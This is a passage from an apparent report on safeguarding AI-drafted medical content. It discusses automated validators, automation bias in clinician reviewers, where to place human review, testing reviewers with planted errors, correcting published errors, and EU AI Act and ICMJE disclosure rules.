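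*Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (Nam, Jeong and Kim, June 2026) describes a toolkit of 21 rule-based programs for checking research papers without using a model. They check things such as references, arithmetic and compliance with reporting standards. One program flagged a paper that drew conclusions about patients' future health from data collected at a single point in time, and the wording was then corrected.

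The researchers planted 27 errors in papers and related files. The programs found all 27 and raised no false alarms of the same kinds on the clean versions. A model asked to list every problem found 11. This comparison overstates the programs' advantage for a publisher, because 14 of the errors concerned writing style or program code, and the model found only two of those. It found nine of the other 13, which included errors in references and arithmetic.

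The planted errors were also the kinds the programs were designed to find, so a perfect score shows that the rules work as intended, but not how many natural errors they would miss. Two tests that matter to publishers, for an invented identifier and for a wrong list of authors, were not run because they needed a live database. Nam founded the organisation that releases the toolkit.

The rules raised false alarms too. Because a table had an unexpected layout, one rule flagged a study for ignoring a factor its analysis had included. Another flagged the researchers' own paper, which discussed the forbidden kind of conclusion only to explain the rule.

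### Failing closed

Sometimes a check cannot run because a database is offline, a guideline is missing from the collection, or the validator's answer is unreadable. A pipeline fails open if it lets the text move on anyway, and fails closed if it holds the text until the check has run or a person has released it.

The toolkit that Nam and colleagues built stops work at any hand-off where a check finds an error until someone fixes it. If its reference checker has no connection, it marks all references as unverified instead of letting them pass.

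Models sometimes return answers that software cannot read. When Krishna and colleagues asked five models for 550 responses each in a fixed format, all of GPT-5.5's responses met the requirements, but 13–28% of those from the four small open-weight models did not. Software that looks only for the word "contradicted" would treat each of these failures as a pass. VeriFact asked again, with slightly more randomness each time, until the answer was readable. A publisher that does this should limit the number of attempts and hold the claim if none succeeds.

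Failing closed can delay a lot of text. If an article contains 40 claims and each has an independent 1% chance that its check cannot run, about a third of articles will have at least one unchecked claim (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%). The publisher can reduce the delay by having the software complete the other checks and show an editor only the unchecked claims. The software should label these "not checked" rather than "unsupported", since the editor may only need to open the guideline and compare one number.

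## What human reviewers catch and where to place them

Every check described so far leaves errors for a person to find. In the two experiments closest to this task, clinicians missed about half of the omissions in medical summaries and about two thirds of the faulty draft replies to patients. Reviewers who know that software has already checked the text may also look less carefully.

### Automation bias

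Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when it is wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential account by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They attribute the bias to how people divide their limited attention. People are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about.

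Suppose a validator checks the 40 claims in an article and flags four. A busy editor will probably spend most of their time on those four. That is reasonable if the validator rarely misses anything, but an error among the 36 approved claims could then get less attention from the editor, who is the last person able to catch it.

This is an inference, because no published experiment seems to have tested how a "passed" label affects people who review medical text. The closest experiments tested the effects of faulty drafts, wrong advice, citations and warning flags.

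### Faulty replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation with 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that each doctor reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a serious error. One misspelt a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

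In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of them missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent a given faulty draft unchanged, so at least a fifth edited it and still left the error in. A publisher therefore can't treat edits as proof that someone checked the facts. In the survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

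Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. The experiment measured the errors the doctors missed but did not test why they missed them. It had no group that reviewed the same replies believing a person had written them, and some of the errors may just have been hard to spot.

These results weaken the common reassurance that a clinician signs every note an AI scribe writes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined 565 notes from three commercial scribes. They filtered out the less important suspected errors and had two AI models try to refute the rest. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. If clinicians missed two thirds of these errors, as in Biro's simulation, about one signed note in five would still contain an error. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two different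 tasks and assumes one error per faulty note.

### Trials of wrong advice

A randomised trial can show more directly whether wrong AI output misleads people. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors are still vulnerable after training and when using the AI is optional. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o, now an old model. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors.

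About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, and those who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones. Part of that gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from flawed advice. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects. Either way, the course did not fully protect the physicians who received flawed suggestions.

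A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, comes closest to testing how a validator's rating affects human reviewers. It gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. For one group, three models from different families rated each recommendation, much as validators in a pipeline would, and the physicians saw the average rating as a number and a traffic light. They also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

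Verdicts from other models can therefore help, at least when combined with a reminder that the first model makes mistakes. But the overall score doesn't show how physicians responded when a wrong recommendation had a green light, which is equivalent to a publisher's validator passing an error.

Wrong AI output misleads experts less often in some settings. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read tissue images with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers attributed 12 losses of accuracy (10% of the wrong predictions) to a pathologist adopting a wrong prediction. A pathologist can check the prediction against the image, whereas an editor often has to find the evidence first.

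### When a citation makes an error more convincing

Showing the source beside each claim saves the editor that search, but it can also make a wrong claim more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found this effect with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer and citations from CORA, a retrieval system built for the study on Llama 4 Scout. The physician judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and then gave a final answer.

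Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong.

| Physician's judgment of the sources | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|
| No source supported CORA's wrong answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| At least one source supported it | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

The groups are small, and the researchers did not assign support at random. Some wrong answers may have been more tempting to begin with, and physicians who had already accepted CORA's answer may have read the source more generously. The pattern is still a warning for publishers, because a passage can be real and relevant but concern different patients. Asking the editor to confirm the patient group, dose and interval separately might work better than asking whether the source supports the claim, but Chanda and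 colleagues did not test this.

A validator's explanation of why it passed a sentence may not help the reviewer notice a mistaken pass. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Reviewing with the source

No published experiment seems to have given the source document to some reviewers and withheld it from others. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, come closest, but they gave every reviewer the source and varied whether software flagged likely omissions and unsupported statements. Three clinicians carried out 75 reviews of AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays, 37 of them with flags. They highlighted important sentences in the source that the summary had left out, then edited the summary.

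| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions the clinician highlighted or the software flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

Without flags, the clinicians missed half of the omissions, even though they had the source open and had been told to look for them. Individual clinicians found 70%, 63% and 20%. With flags, the clinicians' own detection was about ten percentage points higher, which could be due to chance.

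The 79.0% counts an omission as covered if the software flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. Clinicians themselves highlighted only about half of the flagged sentences. GPT-5 compared the edited summaries with the sources and found that editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. The flags therefore pointed clinicians to more omissions without measurably improving the final text. One possible reason is that fewer than one in five flags marked a true omission, according to the study's answer key. But the clinicians' own highlights were no more precise, so the key, which GPT-5 also produced, may have been too narrow.

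The study's figures also do not suggest that clinicians paid less attention to text without a flag. The software missed 43.3% of the omissions, and clinicians found about half of those (22.3% of all omissions), the same share that they found when working without any flags. They also removed or rewrote 58% of the false sentences that had no flag, compared with 51% of those that had one. However, all three clinicians were co-authors of the paper, and the absence of a flag does not mean the same thing as a "passed" mark.

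How much the source helps reviewers depends on what they already know. An obstetric dietitian may notice from memory that the vitamin D article lacks a warning about cod liver oil. A general medical editor could read the same article several times without noticing the omission, and would need the guideline or a list of essential facts to catch it.

### Do people miss omissions more than false statements?

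Validators miss far more omissions than false statements. Fox and colleagues suggest that people may not share this weakness, because the doctors in Biro's simulation caught between a quarter and a third of each kind of error. But the simulation used only four faulty drafts, so its results reflect those four errors more than omissions in general.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear difference in a much larger experiment outside medicine. Each of 800 online workers read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about an image and a short text, and had to say whether the reasoning contained an error.

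| Explanation | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

A confident tone reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with a neutral one. Readers who agreed with the AI's verdict also reported fewer errors, though noticing an error may also cause disagreement. These were lay readers who spent little time on a single text, so the percentages don't apply to medical editors. But medical drafts often have the same confident tone, and an editor who already believes that vitamin D prevents pre-eclampsia has less reason to question a sentence that says so.

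### What a trial of teaching cases measured

Medical educators often judge AI material by asking students about it. In *Perceived Ratings of AI-Generated and Expert-Reviewed vs Clinician-Developed Virtual Cardiology Patient Scenarios*, Bantidos, Dafli and colleagues (2026) randomised 131 fifth-year students in Thessaloniki to one of two interactive cases about a patient with a heart attack. A team of five wrote one case. GPT-5 wrote the other, and a professor of cardiology and a professor of emergency medicine reviewed it in two rounds. The professors could change the text only by asking the model to do it. The students did not know that AI had written one of the cases.

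| Rating from 1 to 5 | Clinician-written case | AI-generated, expert-reviewed case |
|---|---|---|
| Realism and validity | 3.81 | 4.11 |
| Mental effort (lower is easier) | 3.67 | 3.03 |
| Self-reported learning | 3.64 | 3.86 |
| Engagement and satisfaction | 4.16 | 4.28 |

The differences in realism and mental effort were statistically significant, the one in learning was borderline, and the one in engagement could be due to chance. The team estimated afterwards that the AI case took half a day and the other took a weekend day and two afternoons.

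Student ratings do not measure accuracy, because a student who learns a wrong dose from a realistic, well-organised case has no reason to mark it down. The trial also did not test what the students learned. It used only one case of each kind, so the differences may come from the stories rather than from who wrote them. No group used the AI case before expert review, so the trial can't show what the two professors contributed. The team would have to count the errors in the draft and in the final case to find that out.

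### Where to place the reviewer

A publisher can ask a person to read everything, only the flagged passages, or the flagged passages plus a random sample of the rest. It can also have two people read everything independently, or hide the validator's results from the reviewer until after a first reading.

The batch of 10,000 statements used to calculate the escape rate contains 200 errors. The validator flags 140 of them, along with 980 correct statements, and passes the other 60 errors. All the figures below are assumptions, although two can be compared with measured results.

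| Assumption | Figure | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check a statement against its source | 1 minute | About 2.5 minutes in the VeriFact study, where clinicians searched patient records |
| Flagged errors that the reviewer corrects | 95% | None |
| Unflagged errors that the reviewer notices | 50% | 50.4% of omissions in the study by Bedi and colleagues |
| Errors noticed before seeing any flags | 140 of 200, including 30 of the 60 that the validator passed | None |
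| Errors missed by one reviewer that a second finds | One third | None |
| Unflagged statements about doses, interactions or warnings | 1,500, with the same error rate as other unflagged text | None |

With these figures, each gate gives the following result.

| Gate | Hours | Errors found | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything, with flags shown | 167 | 163 | 1.0 |
| Read only flagged statements | 19 | 133 | 7.1 |
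| Read a random sample of 1,000 unflagged statements | 17 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Read all 1,500 unflagged high-risk statements | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Two reviewers independently read everything, with flags shown | 333 | 175 | 0.5 |
| Read everything before seeing the flags, then check the flags | 184 | 163 | 0.9 |

Reviewers who read only the flagged statements find seven times as many errors per hour as those who read everything, but they leave 67 errors in the text, 60 of which nobody has looked at. The number of errors they find depends heavily on the validator. If it missed 60% of errors instead of 30%, reviewers would find only 76 of the 200.

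Reviewing a random sample of unflagged text turns up few errors because the text contains few, but the sample is used to estimate how many remain. Reviewing high-risk statements turns up errors at the same hourly rate, because the calculation assumes they contain no more errors than the rest, but a wrong dose can do more harm than a wrong date.

A second reviewer doubles the cost and finds 12 more errors. They would find more if the first reviewer were as weak as the clinician who found 20% of omissions, but training or replacing the first reviewer might then be cheaper. The second reviewer has to work from the original draft, because seeing the first reviewer's edits would suggest that someone has already checked the rest.

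In the table, hiding the validator's verdict adds about 17 hours and finds no additional errors, because the calculation assumes that reviewers are equally careful whether or not they see what the validator passed. If a "passed" label halved the share of unflagged errors they noticed, from 50% to 25%, reviewers would find 148 errors by reading everything with the labels shown, but would still find 163 by reading first without them. Each of the 15 extra errors would take little more than an hour to find, compared with about 14 hours for each extra error found by a second reviewer.

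Evidence on the order of review comes from diagnosis rather than editing. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' performance whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians who work alone first can therefore still benefit from AI afterwards, but forming an opinion first does not fully protect them from its errors. Chanda's physicians all answered before seeing CORA's answer, yet they abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers when CORA was wrong.

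The calculation leaves out omissions, which a person who reads only flagged sentences is unlikely to notice. It also leaves out the time that corrections take. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and doctors, suggests that this time can matter.

### Testing attention with planted errors

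A publisher can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in drafts, counting how many the reviewers correct, and removing the rest before publication. Reviewers should know that these tests take place, but not which drafts contain planted errors.

The planted errors should resemble ones the generator has made, such as a slightly wrong dose or a missing warning. To measure how carefully reviewers read text that the validator has passed, the publisher should run the validator on the altered drafts and use only the errors it misses. Otherwise, the test mostly measures whether reviewers respond to flags. The planted errors should also be rare, because a reviewer who finds one in every article will start to read more carefully than usual.

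Suppose a reviewer corrects 28 of 40 planted errors. The detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 82%. If the reviewer also found 14 natural errors in the same drafts, the drafts probably contained about 14 / 0.70 = 20 natural errors, so about six remain. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate alone, anywhere from three to 12 remaining errors is plausible. The estimate will be too low if natural errors are harder to notice than planted ones.

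The same method could answer the question about the "passed" label. The publisher would show the label on a random half of the drafts, hide it on the other half, and compare the shares of planted errors that reviewers correct. Detecting a fall from 50% to 25% with 80% probability takes about 58 planted errors in each half. A smaller effect, or a test with only a few reviewers, would require more planted errors.

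Planting errors in medical text is itself a risk. The software should keep the original wording, restore it automatically after review, and block publication if any planted error remains.

### Does a person need to read everything?

NHS England's content team has people approve everything that AI generates, and the Australian guideline workshop called for full verification of AI drafts. The strongest reason for full human review is that the generator and validator can make the same mistake. The error then goes unflagged, and only someone who reads unflagged text can find it. A person who knows the subject may also notice a missing warning that no sentence-level check would reveal.

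The opposing view is that routine approval gives false assurance. In Biro's simulation, a doctor reviewed every reply, but most of the serious errors were still sent. Readers can see from a reviewer's name that an expert checked an article, but not whether the expert opened the guideline or only skimmed the text. Flo Health reports faster review and higher output, which make this concern more pressing. On this view, a publisher should focus its experts' time on doses, interactions and warnings, and check the rest less closely.

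The two views differ mainly on how many errors people notice in text that looks fine. In the batch above, reading the 8,880 unflagged statements takes 148 hours. If the reviewer notices half of the 60 errors in them, finding each one takes about five hours, which many publishers would accept for medical advice. If the reviewer notices one in ten, finding each one takes about 25 hours, and the other 54 are published under an expert's name.

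A person can approve every article without checking every sentence in the same way. An editor could compare each dose, interaction and warning with the guideline before seeing the validator's verdict, look for missing items on the list of essential facts, and then read the rest with the flags shown. Planting errors in the rest would show whether that last reading catches enough to justify the time it takes.

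## Errors after publication and who answers for them

An error that gets past the editor stays in the article until somebody notices it, and other writers and AI systems can copy it in the meantime. There seems to be no publicly documented case of a medical error getting past both a validator and a human reviewer. Publishers seldom describe their internal checks, so the known cases show that an error reached readers but not which check failed.

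### Two published cases

In May 2025, the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province, published a 526-page, ten-year hiring plan for its health service. The consulting firm Deloitte had written it for $1.6 million. That November, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* reported that at least four of the plan's citations were to papers that do not exist. One was to an article on the cost-effectiveness of recruiting health workers locally, which CTV News says was never published. Fortune (2025) reports that the plan drew on invented papers for its cost-effectiveness analyses and credited real researchers with papers they had not worked on.

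Deloitte and the health department could both have looked up the references, but neither seems to have published an account of its checks. The Independent's journalists at first inferred that AI had played a role. Their article *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, published after the firm had commented, described the errors as generated by AI. Deloitte called itself "fully responsible for the quality of our work". Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations* reported that the firm acknowledged the citations were wrong but stood by the plan, and that the government asked it to check its work.

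Replacing a false reference isn't enough to support the claim that relied on it. If an invented article was the only evidence for a claim about the cost of local recruitment, the claim must be removed unless real evidence supports it.

The other case is bixonimania, the eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented and described in fake preprints. One preprint stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Osmanovic Thunström recounts in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that a peer-reviewed paper still cited bixonimania as an emerging disorder of the skin around the eyes.

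On 30 March 2026, the journal *Cureus* retracted a study of dark skin around the eyes. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The editors no longer trusted the work's accuracy or origin. The authors disagreed with the retraction.

The notice does not name the disease, explain how the journal found the problem or mention AI. The subject fits bixonimania. An AI tool may have supplied the reference, or the authors may have copied it from a search result. Either way, anyone who had read the preprint would have learned that its patients did not exist.

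### How a published error becomes a source

Suppose the vitamin D article is published with a dose of 10 milligrams instead of 10 micrograms. The wrong dose can then come back into the pipeline as evidence in three ways.

| Route | How the dose returns | Why correcting the article may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Another publisher adds the article to its source collection, and a generator repeats the dose | The collection may keep the copy it made before the correction |
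| Training | An AI company collects the page, and a later model learns the dose from it | The model has already learned the dose |
| Citation | An author repeats the dose in a leaflet and cites the article | The leaflet still contains the dose |

A source-grounded check can then do harm. If the collection contains both the article and the leaflet, a validator will find two documents that support the wrong dose, with no sign in the text that one was copied from the other.

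Osmanovic Thunström planned the bixonimania experiment around Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training. The fake material was a few blog posts and the preprints, which Osmanovic Thunström expected developers to filter out. Chatbots picked up both. At first, they suggested bixonimania only after ruling out conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. Osmanovic Thunström said they presented it as better established after a journal article cited it.

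That last observation did not come from a controlled test. Many chatbots also search the web, so the experiment can't separate what the models learned in training from what they retrieved. But it does show that an invented condition passed from preprints to chatbots and into a journal.

Invented references are still rare, making up about one in 24,000 of the references verified in the *Lancet* audit, based on totals reported by CIDRAP. The audit's figures do not show how often later authors copy an invented reference from an earlier paper.

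There is better evidence of copying for an older kind of fake, the articles that businesses called paper mills fabricate and sell to researchers. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* identified 17 systematic reviews that each cited such articles at least three times. One cited 13 paper mill articles that journals have retracted. Another, which cited at least five paper mill articles, was cited in a 2023 US federal rule that added uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. The rule may have had ample other evidence for the addition.

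A publisher can avoid feeding its own errors back into the pipeline by keeping AI-drafted articles out of the source collection and retrieving the guidelines behind them instead. In *Use of AI by Authors*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, similarly tells authors not to cite AI-generated material as a primary source.

### When guidelines change

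A correct article can become wrong when the guideline it is based on changes. The Onkopedia committee made 30 substantive changes to a single lymphoma guideline between 2021 and 2025, and any of them could have made an article based on the old version wrong. Asking a model to update the article is not enough on its own, because a model unaware of a new guideline presents the old advice as confidently as it presents settled knowledge (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*).

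How long outdated advice stays online depends on how the publisher looks for it. Suppose a publisher has 3,000 articles, and guideline changes make a different 300 of them outdated each year. The publisher can recheck every article on a fixed schedule, spreading the work evenly over time, or search for the affected articles whenever a guideline changes and correct them within two weeks. The table assumes that every recheck finds the problem.

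| Method | Rechecks a year | Average time an article is outdated | Outdated articles at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every article every three years | 1,000 | 18 months | 450 |
| Every article every year | 3,000 | 6 months | 150 |
| Only affected articles, after each change | 300 | 2 weeks | about 12 |

Searching for affected articles after each guideline change takes the least work and leaves the fewest outdated articles online, but it depends on somebody noticing the change and on a record of which guideline passages each article uses. The publisher still needs scheduled rechecks to find changes it missed and errors that were in an article from the start.

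### When the validator changes

A validator can behave differently when its model version changes, even if the prompt stays the same. Different training changes the information a model can draw on, how readily it flags errors and how it responds to instructions. In the MEDEC test, for example, GPT-5 flagged far more of the flawed texts than GPT-4.1 did, but also more than twice as many of the correct ones. A publisher that switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 would have to allow its editors more time for false alarms. A newer version can also be worse at a particular task, as GPT-5.4 was in Verily's pipeline.

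The publisher should therefore lock the exact version where it can, and run any new version on the old one's test set before switching. Comparing only the total number of errors caught isn't enough. If the new version catches ten errors that the old one missed but misses ten that the old one caught, the detection rate stays the same, even though the ten new misses could all be wrong doses.

Running the new version on articles already online can also reveal old errors. An editor has to check each flagged passage against the sources, since many of the flags will be false alarms.

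### Records, corrections and translations

When someone discovers an error, the publisher has to find out where else it occurs. That is much easier if the software has kept a record of each published version.

| What the publisher needs to find out | Record to keep |
|---|---|
| Which articles used the same faulty source | The source, version and passage behind each claim |
| Which drafts the same validator passed | The model version, prompt and verdicts |
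| Whether a person checked the sentence | The reviewer's name, edits and time of approval |
| What readers saw, and for how long | Every published version, with dates |
| Which other texts repeat the error | Links to translations, summaries and leaflets |

Reader reports can help correct errors if each article has a visible way to submit them and they go to someone with the authority to remove a sentence. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that an article is right. DeVerna and colleagues argue that fluent, confident text gives people no sign that anything is wrong. Someone wrongly reassured by an article may never connect a late diagnosis with what they read.

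If an error could cause harm, the publisher should remove the sentence containing it before looking for the right wording. If the error is in a dose, the correction note should give the old dose, the new dose and the dates. If the publisher silently changed "10 milligrams" to "10 micrograms", a reader who had written down the first dose would have no reason to check it again.

*Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction* proposes that journal editors stop treating non-existent references like typesetting errors. Editors would correct these references quickly and prominently, open a formal review if a paper contained several, and retract the paper in serious cases. The article also suggests spot-checks after provisional acceptance, with some papers chosen at random and others by risk. The checker would check only whether the cited work exists and supports the claim. A health publisher could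 run the same check on articles already online. ICMJE (2026) refers editors deciding on retractions to the 2025 guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics.

A wrong dose corrected in the original may remain in texts made from it, such as a Polish translation, a summary box, an app notification or a printed leaflet. The publisher should take down the digital versions as soon as it confirms the error, tell anyone who distributes copies, and restore each text once a person has checked it. Translations should be checked by someone who reads the language. DeVerna and colleagues cite evidence that models' answers to health questions are substantially less accurate outside English, so a validator that works well on the original may do worse on the translation.

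### The EU's disclosure rule

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when AI has generated or altered text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty, in Article 50(4), does not apply if people have reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these terms. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. They count public health as a matter of public interest. One example is a lifestyle website's article, partly rewritten by AI, that compares the effects of diets on a disease in middle-aged women. The duty also covers publishers outside the EU that direct or authorise distribution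 in the EU. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

The European Commission's official web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, still gives 2 August as the starting date. A July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not postpone the duty to label text. Within Article 50, it delayed only the requirement that companies providing AI systems put machine-readable marks in the output, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August, which had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Publishers must label text published on or after 2 August, even if it was generated earlier, unless the exception applies. Text they put online before that date needs no label.

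For a text to qualify for the exception through human review, one or more people with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine its substance and at least check the facts. Alternatively, a responsible editor with the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds can exercise control over it. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval do not count. One of the Commission's examples of a failure is a pipeline much like those covered here, in which one AI system writes articles, another reviews and edits them, and a human editor makes only a superficial grammar check.

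The publisher must also name whoever holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and put contact details where readers can easily find them. The named party can be a company, a person or a role such as editor-in-chief.

The exception no longer applies if a model makes a substantive change after sign-off. A publisher that uses AI to simplify, summarise or translate an approved article therefore has to send the new text through human review again or label it.

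The guidelines leave several practical questions open:

- They do not specify whether the reviewer of a medical article must be a clinician, or how many facts the reviewer must check.
- They do not address a reviewer who reads only the passages that a validator flagged. In the batch of 10,000 statements used earlier, that reviewer would leave almost 89% of the text to automated review alone, so the exception probably would not apply.
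- They do not define when a change after sign-off is substantive. Correcting a comma presumably isn't, but simplifying a warning could be.
- They set no minimum for the share of errors that a review must catch.

A careful reviewer can therefore miss half of the errors and still meet the definition. The article will then carry no AI label, though a label would only indicate the text's origin and not its accuracy.

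Publishers can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice, published in June 2026. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories commit to having policies for human review and to ensuring that someone holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission offers an optional icon for text that does need a label. Publishers that do not sign must show that they comply in other ways, and records of who checked what would help.

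### The medical journals' rule

ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). AI tools cannot be authors, because they cannot take responsibility for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. Human authors are responsible for everything they submit, including the parts a model wrote.

Authors must disclose in the cover letter and in the paper how they used AI. Unlike the EU rule, this requirement has no exception for text that people have reviewed. Failing to disclose may lead to a correction, and in some circumstances journals may treat it as misconduct.

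The rules also affect journals that want to use validators. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* requires editors and reviewers to be open about their use of AI, including which tool they used and why. Without the authors' explicit permission, they should not upload a submitted manuscript to a system that cannot guarantee confidentiality.

ICMJE's recommendations make clear who is responsible for an error. ICMJE also tells authors to review AI-generated content carefully because it can be incorrect, incomplete or biased. The recommendations do not set out a method for this review, such as opening every cited paper or comparing each number with its source.

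### Harm that nobody records

DeVerna and colleagues argue that harm from AI health information mostly goes unrecorded. They describe a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet and then replaced table salt with sodium bromide. He was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors learned that he had used ChatGPT only after days of treatment and could not retrieve the conversation, so they never knew exactly what answer he had received.

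Other kinds of health guidance usually leave a record. A doctor's advice goes into the patient's chart, a harmful drug leads to adverse-event reports, and regulators can see a misleading advertisement. Only the user and the company can see a conversation with a commercial chatbot. AI-written posts on social media are public, but readers may not know that AI wrote them, and platforms have withdrawn much of the access researchers once had.

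The paper proposes several remedies:

- Users would have a right to their own health conversations with AI systems, which they could show to a doctor.
- AI companies would disclose harmful or worrying exchanges so that others could collect and investigate them, as happens with side effects of drugs.
- Independent researchers would have continuing access to the systems in use, in all their languages.
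- Platforms would label AI-generated health content and withhold it from wide distribution until experts had vetted it.
- AI and search companies would answer health questions only from sources that professional medical bodies had approved.
- Lawmakers would extend malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. In the US, they would also remove any protection that Section 230, the law shielding platforms from liability for users' content, gives to harmful AI health content.

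The argument explains why nobody can count these harms, which also means it can't establish whether they are common or rare. The paper's vetting proposal also conflicts with its point that AI systems produce health content faster than anyone can review it. Platforms could apply the proposal only by distributing much less of this content or by checking it superficially. Approved sources would help, but they can also contain errors, such as the faulty Sokal formula in the Onkopedia guideline.

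DeVerna and colleagues also say that the EU's labelling duty applies to platforms. According to the European Commission, it applies to the organisation that uses AI to produce the text, not to a platform that only distributes it.

A health publisher is better placed to handle errors than a chatbot company because its articles are public and it can keep every version. It still doesn't know who followed a wrong dose before the correction. Some of the proposed remedies would work on a smaller scale, such as collecting reader reports in one place and sharing confirmed errors with other publishers that use the same sources or models.

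Courts have begun to consider who is liable. In May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about certain publishers that had appeared in its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they rewrite existing material instead of just pointing to it. It also rejected the argument that telling users to verify the results removes Google's responsibility. The ruling is preliminary and concerns damage to reputations, so it does not settle whether a publisher could rely on a disclaimer after printing a wrong dose.
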